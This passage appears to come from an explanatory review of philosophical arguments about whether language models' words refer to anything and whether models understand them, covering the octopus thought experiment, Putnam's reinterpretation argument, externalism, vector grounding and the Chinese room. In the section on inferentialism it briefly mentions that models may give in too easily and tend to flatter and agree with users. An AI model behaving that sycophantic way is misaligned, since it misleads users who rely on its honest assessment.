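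In these games, the words depend on sensor data because an agent has no other way to tell its partner which thing it means. The robots in the second set of tasks could use the layout instead, and OpenVLA-OFT relied on it completely. But the games limit what the words can do. An agent can use a word to pick out a wine by its acidity and alcohol content, but it has not learned that people drink wine, that wine is made from grapes or that a bottle makes a good present.

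## Whether words learned from text refer to anything

The agents in a language game can tie a word to a particular wine because they have sensor readings of it. A text-only model has no sensor readings, and it produces the word "wine" only because people wrote it. The word might refer to wine when the model uses it, or it might do so only for the people who read it. Test scores do not settle this question, so philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it using thought experiments and, in one case, a mathematical proof.

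### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument against reference from text through a story in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

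The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similarly worded messages. But when a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, the octopus doesn't know what to say.

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. Their argument runs as follows:

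1. Meaning relates the form of an expression to something outside language.
2. The octopus and a text-only model receive only the form.
3. Form alone does not provide enough evidence to reconstruct the relation.
4. Therefore neither of them can learn meaning.

They add that A alone supplies the meaning of the octopus's replies, because she assumes that they come from a person with something to say and interprets them accordingly.

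The story makes it seem obvious that form is not enough partly because the octopus has so little text to learn from. It has overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes accounts of bear attacks and advice on surviving them. When Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models have done much better on comparable problems, such as choosing a wig to sweep the floor. Bender and Koller predicted only that a system trained on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", which is hard to disprove because they did not specify how sensitive the test must be.

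One part of the octopus argument holds even if text-only models perform better. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, and neither could a text-only model, which has no way to examine the row. In Marconi's terms, both lack referential competence. But this does not settle whether their words refer, because in Putnam's example a speaker who cannot pick out an elm still refers to elms.

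### Reinterpreting every word at once

Suppose the octopus learned every relation among English words. An argument that Putnam developed in the late 1970s implies that these relations would still fit many different sets of referents.

An interpretation of a language assigns a thing to each name and a set of things, or of pairs of things, to each predicate. Let I be the normal interpretation, and let π be any rule that swaps things around, such as one that exchanges Texas with the moon and leaves everything else alone. A new interpretation then assigns to each name the thing that π puts in place of its old referent, and makes the same replacement throughout the set for each predicate. For any name a and predicate P:

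I(a) is in I(P) if and only if π(I(a)) is in π(I(P))

If "Texas" is reinterpreted to refer to the moon, "Texas borders Oklahoma" stays true as long as "borders" is reinterpreted to apply to the moon and Oklahoma instead of Texas and Oklahoma. If the other words are reinterpreted to match, every other sentence also keeps its truth value, and every valid inference remains valid. In Putnam's own example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, and he chose the new interpretation so that "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation.

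Applied to language models, the argument is:

1. From text alone, a learner can discover at most which sentences are true and how they relate to one another.
2. Many different assignments of referents preserve all of this.
3. Therefore nothing that the learner discovers determines what its words refer to.

But Putnam did not direct this argument at machines, and it applies to people too. Adding a camera to a model would not help, because the swap can also reinterpret the internal states that the camera adds, such as one that occurs in front of yellow things. If the argument showed that text-only models do not refer to anything, it would also show that people do not.

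Since people do refer to things, something besides structure must determine what they refer to, and causation is an obvious candidate. People surveyed Texas, settled there and drew maps of it, so their use of "Texas" traces back to dealings with Texas rather than with the moon. Putnam anticipated this answer and objected that a theory of how causes determine reference is just more sentences, which anyone can reinterpret like the rest. Lewis and others replied that the causal connections themselves determine reference, whether or not anyone has a theory about them. This reply seems right, and it gives a reason to ask how a language model's training text came about, since that history might determine what the words refer to even though the patterns in the text do not.

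### What a proof about programs establishes

Bender and Koller also imagined training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, without showing it what they do when they run. Critics pointed out that programmers often include tests in their code. A test might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write assertions they expect to be true, the code itself contains evidence about what it means.

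Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, investigated how far such evidence could take an ideal learner. Their learner can ask whether two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if they have the same value in κ, and 0 if they do not

The learner uses the answers to give each expression a representation. A second program, which cannot make queries, must then decide from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If the second program is always right, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language.

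The result depends on whether the language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent because 2+6 is 8 in any sum, but a language with variables is not, because the value of x depends on what the program did earlier.

Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is always possible for strongly transparent languages. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and checks whether each has the same value as the target expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the list as the target's representation. If "8" is the first string equal to "2+6", then "2+6", "4+4" and "8" all get the same number. The search always ends because the learner eventually reaches the target expression.

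They proved that emulation can be impossible for languages without this property. Their example is a family of short programs containing an expression, leq(), that is true when a number n is less than a limit M. The limit is fixed within each language, but the learner does not know its value, and there may be no limit. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000 and leq() was true each time. M could be 1,001, or there could be no limit. Both possibilities fit every answer so far, but leq() would be false for n = 1,001 in the first case and true in the second. However many questions the learner asks, two such possibilities remain.

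The impossibility result holds only when the learner may ask a finite number of questions but must be right in every one of infinitely many contexts and for every language in the family. If n could not exceed a million, about 20 questions would be enough to find the limit, because each could halve the remaining range. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold. English is not strongly transparent, since words like "it" and "she" can change referents from one use to the next.

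*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) later tested the role of transparency by training models of the same types as GPT-2 and RoBERTa on expressions in a strongly transparent logical language. The models could then consistently evaluate and compare the expressions, but they did substantially worse when the transparency was removed and everything else was kept the same. Text-only training can therefore teach a model how expressions relate in value, at least in a favourable case.

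Neither half of the proof is really about reference. A learner that gives "2+6" and "4+4" the same position in a list has grouped them correctly, but that does not make the position stand for the number eight. The impossibility result is also not specific to text. A camera would not help with leq(), because no finite number of observations can show that there is no limit. The proof also assumes that the value of an expression depends only on the words around it, so "the dog" in a given passage would have to refer to the same dog no matter who said it or where.

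### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend language models with an older theory called conceptual-role semantics. On this theory, the meaning of an internal state comes from its relations to other internal states. For example, someone's concept of a lemon leads her to think that it is a fruit, to expect a sour taste and to consider squeezing it over fish. The argument is:

1. What a state means depends on the role it plays among other states.
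2. By learning from text, a model can acquire states that play many of the same roles as human concepts.
3. Therefore its states can have much of the same meaning.

This argument implies that researchers cannot decide whether a model's states have meaning just by knowing its training data or that it learned to predict words. They have to examine how those states relate to one another. The studies of colour words give the argument some support, since text-only models recovered part of the human arrangement of colours.

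The best reply is that a word's role cannot be all there is to its meaning, because Putnam's swap preserves every role and changes the referents. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that roles may be enough for logical words. Anyone who knows that "A and B" implies A, implies B and follows from the two together probably knows all there is to the meaning of "and". "Lemon" is different because it is also supposed to apply to lemons. But this reply does not refute Piantadosi and Hill, because their argument concerns a part of meaning other than reference, as their title, *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, indicates.

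The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard makes the bolder claim that a learner can probably work out what words refer to from text. Xie and Alanwar summarise the reason, which is that higher-order statistics of co-occurrence are stable across languages and across modalities such as text and images. These statistics describe the overall pattern of relations among words, not just which words appear side by side. In outline:

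1. Language and images show similar patterns because both reflect the same world.
2. The pattern is irregular enough for each word to fit in only one place.
3. Therefore a learner can identify a word's referent from its place in the pattern.

Suppose that in a model of text the distance from "lemon" to "lime" is 1, from "lime" to "dog" 7 and from "lemon" to "dog" 8. A model of photographs contains three unnamed kinds of thing, X, Y and Z, and the distance from X to Y is 1, from Y to Z 7 and from X to Z 8. Only one pairing of words with kinds matches all three distances, so X must be lemons, Y limes and Z dogs. Putnam's swap does not interfere with this, because the distances between the photographs are already fixed and may not be redefined to suit another pairing.

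The example works because somebody has supplied the photographs, whereas a text-only model has no photographs to compare with its words. Søgaard's argument therefore supports the claim that text contains enough information for a learner with some access to the world to identify many referents, but it does not show that a model without such access has identified them. Real patterns also match much less closely than the invented numbers, as the comparisons of language and vision models showed.

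### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Externalists hold that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, including facts about other speakers. They deny that a learner has to work out what a word refers to, which is an assumption behind most of the arguments so far.

In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke criticised the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description of its bearer. Many people have heard only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Kripke pointed out that Richard Dedekind had discovered them earlier. If the theory were right, these people would be talking about Dedekind when they said "Peano", but they are talking about Peano and are wrong about what he discovered.

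Kripke proposed instead that somebody first names a person or thing, and that speakers then pass the name along a chain. A speaker at the end of the chain can refer to Peano without being able to describe him correctly. Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and calls her pet aardvark "Napoleon" has started a new chain.

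Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. He could say nothing about elms that did not also apply to beeches, yet his words "elm" and "beech" referred to different trees, so the difference in reference could not come from his concepts. He called the reliance on experts to tell the trees apart the division of linguistic labour.

This suggests an argument for reference in language models:

1. A speaker can refer to things that she can neither recognise nor describe correctly, by belonging to a community that uses a word for them.
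2. A language model gets its words from such a community.
3. If that is enough to belong to the community, the model's words refer to things.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that the history of a model's training text may be enough for the model's words to refer. The text consists of strings of symbols, but people wrote most of them to talk about particular things. By the same argument, the octopus's word "coconut" may refer, because the octopus got the word from two people who had been using it for coconuts.

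A language model writes "Peano" because people wrote the name first, whereas ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano" would have made the same tracks if nobody had ever had that name. But this difference does not show that the model itself refers to Peano. A photocopier also prints "Peano" because somebody wrote it, and nobody would say that the photocopier refers to Peano, even though the copy may.

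Kripke's condition about intention would exclude the photocopier, and it might exclude language models too. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues first that the same words can express many different things, so a speaker's intentions must determine which of them the words mean, and second that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs mean nothing. The first claim is strong for an isolated word like "bank" but weaker for a whole conversation, where the context often leaves only one sensible reading and a transformer's vectors for the word depend on that context. The second claim is hard to assess without an agreed account of what an intention is. If Kripke's condition requires only that a speaker go on using a name in the established way, a small child can meet it without thinking about reference, and perhaps a model can too.

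There is some evidence that language models pass words back to the linguistic community as well as learning from it. Xie and Alanwar report that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release. A person could also learn Peano's name from a chatbot and then use it to refer to Peano, and the chain connecting the name to him would then run through the model. But such a chain can also run through a printed encyclopedia, so passing words on does not by itself make something a speaker.

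Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) ask whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. A library contains text that refers to things, but does not refer to anything itself. They argue that even new sentences from a model could inherit their meaning from the human text it learned from. This is harder to argue when a model invents a name for something new, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its referent. Such cases would be easier to explain if models had beliefs and intentions of their own.

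The externalist argument is therefore a good reason to think that much of what a model writes refers to things, as the words on a printed page do. Whether the model is a member of the language community, or only a very flexible way of reproducing that community's text, depends on what membership requires. The examples of Peano and the elms don't settle this because they involve only people.

### The vector grounding problem

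Coelho Mollo and Millière approach the question through a model's internal states instead of its membership of a community. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them and not just for its users. Language models compute with vectors, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding question the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five kinds of grounding:

| Kind | What it connects the word "dog" to |
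|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored images of dogs, the sound of barking and so on |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a database or other store of knowledge |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. Their objection to sensorimotor grounding, that it only ties one representation to another, also applies to the other three kinds. A stored image might be about dogs because it resembles them, but then the reference comes from the resemblance rather than from the connection between the image and the word. Logical words are a partial exception, since relations may be enough for them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem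 remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories about what makes states of the brain represent things:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, through a causal connection that may be indirect.
2. A history of selection, such as evolution or learning, has given the state the function of carrying that information.

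The first condition is easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. But anything that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it, and smoke cannot. The second condition makes mistakes possible. Some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges helped animals act successfully. When an optical illusion makes these neurons respond to an edge that isn't there, they fail at their function, just as a heart does when it stops pumping blood.

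Text-only models can meet the first condition because people who deal with the world wrote the text they learn from. People rely on others in a similar way. Few have been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because of what others have told them.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's basic training rewards it for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. Suppose people choose the more accurate answer from each of many pairs, and training makes the chosen answers more probable. If the model answers questions about acidity correctly because some of its internal states carry information about lemons, the training preserves those states because they carry that information. Success now depends on what lemons are like, not only on which words usually follow which. The model can still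 make mistakes, since a state can sometimes fail to perform its function.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough for reference. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its internal states came to encode whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When researchers changed the state for one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Tracking the board is an efficient way to predict legal moves, so training favoured states that tracked it. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited areas, because most text follows much looser rules than a board game.

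On this account, whether a model's states refer to anything depends more on the model's history than on whether it has cameras or a body. A new model whose random starting values happened to match those of a fully trained one would write the same sentences, but its states would have no functions and would not be about anything. Cameras and bodies do not guarantee reference. CLIP learned only to match pictures with captions, which probably gave its states no function beyond the matching. SayCan, a robot system, uses a language model to break instructions into steps, but the model learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Robots whose language component does learn from success and failure are more promising candidates for reference.

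The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that further training adds too little to a model's abilities to be what makes its words refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and reference are separate questions. Simple animals have states that represent things, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states. The reply is fair because their second condition concerns a state's purpose, not how well the system performs.

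A more serious worry is that the further training rewards answers that people believe are accurate, whether or not they are. If the raters share a mistaken belief about lemons, training favours the mistaken answer, and the states it preserves may have the function of tracking what raters think. The simplified example avoids this by assuming that judges rank answers only by how true they are. The argument is stronger when success depends on what actually happens, such as whether a robot drops a cup or a program crashes.

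The conditions may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about their paper, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also adjust simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. By this standard, a car's cruise control would have states about speed. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they already hold that neurons represent edges without understanding anything. But if reference is this common, showing that a language model has it is less significant than it first appears.

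A model could meet the conditions without its word "lemon" referring to lemons in particular. In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might divide up the world quite differently from human concepts, because the two developed under such different pressures. A state active when the model writes "lemon" could be about something that only partly overlaps with lemons.

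### Whose grounding it is

Harnad offers a different explanation of why language models do so well. People can learn new words from descriptions, but he argues that this indirect grounding depends on direct grounding. Someone who learns "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes" relies on her own experience of horses and stripes. A text-only model has no directly grounded words. He attributes its success to the grounding of the people who wrote the text and to regularities in language that appear only in very large amounts of text.

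Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé reach a similar conclusion in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how objects and the connections between them combine. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or she can prompt a language model and interpret its output. Unlike the model, the person also has a direct connection to the world through experience.

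If h is the person's situation, including what she wants to know, an answer is sound when:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The left side is the set of claims she takes from the model's output, and the right side is the set of claims a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. Anything outside the second set is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. For example, a model that gives the exact number of lemons on a particular tree is hallucinating if no source supports the figure. On this analysis, language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they use content that people have already grounded.

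The framework is useful for describing when a model is reliable, but it cannot show that the model's words have no referents of their own. Its last step, from the output to a claim about the world, is the user's interpretation. The framework therefore assumes from the start that a person supplies the meaning, as Bender and Koller's story does with A.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Text-only models have no direct contact with lemons, the writers of their training text did, and the models owe much of their success to those writers. The two sides disagree about whether a system can get all of its reference from others, without connecting any of its own words to the world directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of text-only models depends on this being possible, and Harnad rejects it.

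The usual examples do not establish the premise. People who talk about uranium or elms, and blind people who talk about yellow, borrow the reference of some words but have direct experience of what many of their other words refer to. These examples show that a speaker can borrow the reference of almost any one word, but not that she could do so for all her words at once. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call a language model's complete dependence on other people a substantial difference from the biological case.

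Harnad's main reason for rejecting the premise is also not decisive. The learner with the Chinese dictionary can never find out what the characters stand for, but the cases of Peano and the elms show that people can refer to things without being able to find out which things they are. Borrowing every word is not obviously impossible, since the community the words come from has plenty of direct experience.

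If some direct grounding is necessary, Harnad also needs to explain how much. Connecting a model to a thermometer might ground its words "hot" and "cold", but it seems odd that this should also make its word "uranium" start referring to uranium. If he instead required enough grounded words to define the rest of a dictionary, he would have to explain why the words of a learner who is one short should refer to nothing.

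## What it takes to understand a word

A model's word "lemon" could refer to lemons without the model understanding it, so reference and understanding are separate questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write. People disagree partly because they apply different standards for understanding. The differences are easiest to see with the word "red" and four cases: a sighted adult, an adult born blind, a text-only model, and a simple robot that picks up red blocks when told to.

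### Using the word correctly

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Xie and Alanwar retell one of his thought experiments, in which each person has a box and calls its contents a "beetle", but nobody can see into anyone else's box. People could talk about their beetles without difficulty even if every box held something different.

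Inferentialists hold that understanding a word means knowing what justifies applying it, what follows from applying it and what it rules out. The philosopher Robert Brandom compares a person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things. He argues that although the parrot may sort them as reliably as the person, it lacks the concept because it does not know that red things have a colour, or that a shirt that is red all over is not green.

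By this standard, the adult born blind understands "red". She knows that it is a colour, that it is closer to orange than to blue, and that drivers stop at a red light. The robot is in the same position as the parrot. The text-only model can draw the same inferences as the blind adult. *Understanding AI* (2024), which applies philosophical theories of meaning to language models, concludes that they understand language "at least in an elementary sense".

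Brandom also expects speakers to defend what they say and to withdraw it if they can't. Models give reasons on request, but they may give in too easily. Before putting his hypotheses to GPT-4, Harnad asked it to suppress its tendency to flatter and agree with the user. A model that defended its claims when it was right and withdrew them when it was wrong would nearly meet this standard.

### How much speakers need to share

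Wittgenstein imagined that people's boxes might hold different things. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's concepts of common animals and American politicians differ. They gave each of 1,799 people one target word and 36 questions, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. People answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not just guessing. A program then grouped people who answered alike, using more groups only when that explained the answers clearly better.

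Samples of about 100 people fell into 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. How much this matters depends on the sizes of the groups. If pᵢ is the share of people in group i, the chance that two people picked at random are in the same group is:

P(same) = Σ pᵢ²

If one group has 60% of people and four groups have 10% each, the chance that two people picked at random are in the same group is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. With five equal groups, it is 0.20. For the animals in the study, it ranged from about 14% to 70%. But people typically guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

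The groups may partly reflect what people were thinking about when they answered. Someone thinking of ancestry will put a penguin with chickens, and someone thinking of the sea will put it with whales, but both would point to the same bird in a zoo. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of groups was similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers. They disagreed about whether seals are graceful, but this may be a disagreement about what "graceful" means.

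People often have different concepts of a penguin, but their conversations about penguins mostly succeed. Understanding must therefore require less than a shared concept, perhaps only agreement about which birds are penguins and about whatever else matters to the conversation. People can also reach agreement as they talk. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which partners repeatedly discussed the same abstract figures. The partners first described one figure at length as a person skating with both arms out in front, and eventually called it "the ice skater".

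A difference between a model's concept of red and a person's is therefore not enough to show that the model fails to understand the word. A critic would have to show that the difference is larger than the differences between people's own concepts, or that it makes communication break down.

### A range of abilities

Lake and Murphy set a more demanding standard, a list of five things that knowledge of word meaning allows people to do. They compared this list with the systems available when they wrote, the largest of which they tested was GPT-2. Current models do much better:

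| Ability | An early failure | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a scene | A captioning program took a chest of drawers for luggage | Multimodal models mostly succeed |
| Choose words to suit one's goals | Chat programs produced statistically likely replies | Succeed with goals that a user sets |
| Follow instructions | A simulated agent never reached targets to its southwest, having practised only other directions | Succeed with many written tasks, but robots are less reliable |
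| Understand new combinations of words | GPT-2 rated clean bowls as more likely to be sticky than dirty ones | Succeed with most combinations |
| Change beliefs when told something | BERT classed "whales" as mammals but "a whale" as a fish | Succeed within a conversation |

Some of these successes need qualifying. Xie and Alanwar cite studies in which models that accept images often answered without using the image, and models that accept sound used the transcript to answer questions about a voice. Robots can also ignore their instructions, as OpenVLA-OFT did when the layout of the scene was enough to identify the task. A model that learns something in a conversation normally loses it afterwards, unless the system saves a note or someone trains the model further.

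The requirement about goals is the hardest to judge. Lake and Murphy wanted a speaker's words to come from her own desires and plans, whereas a model that books a flight is pursuing its user's goal. But a human travel agent also books flights she doesn't want to take, and she clearly understands the word "flight".

A text-only model cannot describe a scene or pick up a knife. Lake and Murphy ask whether a model's representations of words would support these abilities if someone connected a camera and an arm, so they don't count the missing equipment itself against the model. They thought that the representations of text-only models would fail this test. Engineers have since built many multimodal models around language models, which suggests that the representations are at least a useful starting point. However, the extra training also changes them.

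This standard allows for degrees of understanding. The adult born blind has all five abilities, but she cannot use "red" to describe what is in front of her. The robot can follow one kind of instruction and do little else. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate without sharing concepts, cites evidence that brain damage can impair either inferential or referential competence and leave the other intact.

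Lake and Murphy acknowledge that there is no firm criterion for when a model's knowledge of words is similar enough to a person's. They would give the benefit of the doubt to a system that could sense, move, follow instructions and describe things. Fluent conversation does not persuade them, because some people can talk about a subject for quite a while before anyone notices that they know almost nothing about it.

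### Harnad's two tests

In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) distinguished two versions of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. To pass the first, T2, a machine has to be indistinguishable from a human pen pal. To pass the second, T3, it also has to be a robot that can do everything people can do with the things it writes about. A T3 robot that uses the word "cat" can pick out cats, whether or not anyone is there to interpret what it says. A machine that passes only T2 may depend on its readers to connect its words to cats.

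The text-only model can attempt T2 but not T3. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen in which language models passed a Turing test. Harnad's version is harder because the machine has to correspond with anyone for as long as a real pen pal could. The block-sorting robot fails both tests. The adult born blind passes T2 and has nearly all the abilities T3 covers, but she cannot sort things by colour. On Harnad's theory, she can still learn "red" from descriptions because she has learned many other words from experience.

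Passing T3 would not prove that a robot understands anything. Harnad wrote that nobody can show that grounding is either necessary or sufficient for meaning, and that he was only "betting" on T3.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that passing a test by correspondence is not enough for understanding. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although this was not in the story. The program's defenders claimed that it understood the story.

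Searle imagines himself in a locked room with a large amount of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to send out in response to the characters that come in, and he goes only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the characters coming in are stories and questions, and those he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. His argument is:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out the program by hand.
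2. Doing so would not make him understand Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system but still would not understand Chinese.

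The computer scientist John McCarthy was not convinced by Searle's answer. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr Hyde and the process in his head Dr Jekyll. He argues that Jekyll understands Chinese even though Hyde does not, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. This exposes a gap in Searle's answer, because a process inside a person can have properties that the person lacks, just as a person's cells divide but the person does not. However, it gives no reason to think that the process does understand. Searle complains that the only evidence for this is the quality of the answers, and he disputes that good answers are enough. He adds that his stomach could also count as processing information, though nobody thinks it understands anything.

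Critics who make the robot reply accept that symbols alone are not enough, and they imagine the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) accepts Searle's Chinese room argument against T2, the text-only Turing test, but not against T3, the version for robots. If mental states are only computation, anything that runs the same program should have the same mental states. The man in Searle's argument can memorise a T2 system's program and so become the whole system, yet he can report that he does not understand Chinese. He cannot become a whole T3 robot this way, because he cannot memorise its cameras or legs. He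 is only part of the robot, so his failure to understand does not show that the robot as a whole fails to understand. Harnad concludes that thinking cannot be computation alone, though it may be partly computation.

Searle considered people a kind of machine, and thought an artificial machine could also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied that it could understand just by running a program. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) disagrees, arguing that language models have real understanding and do not merely simulate it.

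### The felt side of understanding

Harnad points out that the argument depends on readers being able to imagine themselves as the man in the room, which is why they readily accept that he does not understand Chinese. The man can report that he does not understand only because understanding is normally a conscious state. Someone could object that he understands Chinese unconsciously, just as a person's fingers may dial a phone number that she cannot recall. Harnad finds unconscious understanding plausible only for short episodes in someone who is otherwise conscious. He thinks a person who exchanged letters for a lifetime without knowing what they meant would be more like a sleepwalker.

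In his later dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad divides understanding "the cat is on the mat" into what a person can do with the sentence and what it feels like to understand it. He credits GPT-4 with an astounding amount of the ability and none of the feeling, but admits that nobody knows why a T3 robot would need the feeling. In *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, Masi (2026) similarly separates "operational" competence from "intrinsic" understanding. Masi argues that intrinsic understanding plausibly requires consciousness, and that a body and sensors might not provide it.

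The adult born blind knows what it is like to follow a sentence about a red dress, but not what it is like to see red. She meets the standard if it requires only the first kind of experience, but not if it requires the second, even though she may use the word "red" perfectly well. Whether the text-only model or the robot meets the standard depends on whether they are conscious, and we cannot tell that from their answers alone.

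When critics objected that people also judge by behaviour whether others understand, Searle replied that the issue is what people attribute to others when they say that they understand, not how they know that others have it. This is a fair reply, but the feeling of understanding is not a reliable guide either. Students often feel they have understood a lecture until they try the exercises. Even if understanding a word requires consciousness, it also requires some of the abilities on Lake and Murphy's list.

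### Thinking without senses

A common argument against language models is that they have no senses and that thought requires senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the second premise. The idea that thought can do without the senses is old. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a man created floating in space, with his vision covered and his limbs held apart, who would still be aware that he existed. Because this man has senses but isn't using them, Chalmers imagines an AI system that has never had senses or mental images, yet judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

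Chalmers argues that if such a thinker is conceivable, it is possible, unless there is a specific reason it isn't. One reason he considers is Barsalou's claim that all human concepts have a sensory basis. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two", and notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts without such a basis. Another is that reference depends on connections with the world, which may be true of "water" but is much less plausible for "two".

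The weakest step is the inference that what people can conceive is possible, because they may have overlooked something that rules it out. Someone might also object that the system only does something resembling thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He answers that a system that meets every condition of the ordinary concept of thinking is thinking.

Chalmers claims only that this argument fails to rule out thought or understanding in language models. He also accepts that thought without senses has significant limits. A system with no senses might think about logic or about itself, but it could at best partly understand redness or riding a bicycle.

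### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree with Harnad that symbols need a connection to something outside them, but not that the connection needs a body. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, and that the other three need an environment that responds consistently to what an agent does, which could be the internet. They imagine an agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online by selling software and data processing. It checks which work pays best and asks a cooperative person to handle bank transfers.

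The conclusion depends heavily on how they define intelligence, as they acknowledge. They concede that an agent may need a body to develop physical intuition, but do not count physical intuition as part of intelligence. They also say that interaction solves the Chinese room problem. Searle had already considered a version of this argument, the robot reply, so they would also need something like Harnad's answer.

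The argument is about intelligence in general, but it also applies to word meaning. The agent could deal directly with what "file", "password" and "download" stand for, since it can open a file or try a password and find out whether it was right. It would know lemons only from text and people's reports. Grounding without a body may therefore work well for some words but leave others, including "red", about as grounded as they are for the text-only model.

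### Facts and standards

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can find out whether a text-only model keeps up a correspondence for years, and whether a robot responds to the word "red" or to the block's position. Searle, Harnad and Masi also treat whether a system is conscious as a question of fact, though there is no agreed test for it.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people could agree about everything an adult born blind can do and feel, and still disagree about whether she fully understands "red". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) avoids the word "understanding" to stay clear of such verbal disputes. Searle was impatient with talk of degrees and definitions because he thought some cases were clear. He understood English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all, and his adding machine understood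 nothing. But clear cases do not settle the unclear ones, and a language model is much less like an adding machine than Schank's program was.

Any standard for understanding a word also has to apply to people. If a text-only model does not understand "red" because it has never seen anything red, then neither does an adult born blind. A critic who wants to treat them differently has to point to some other difference, such as the blind person's consciousness or experience of heat, objects and other people, and explain why that difference matters for understanding a colour word.
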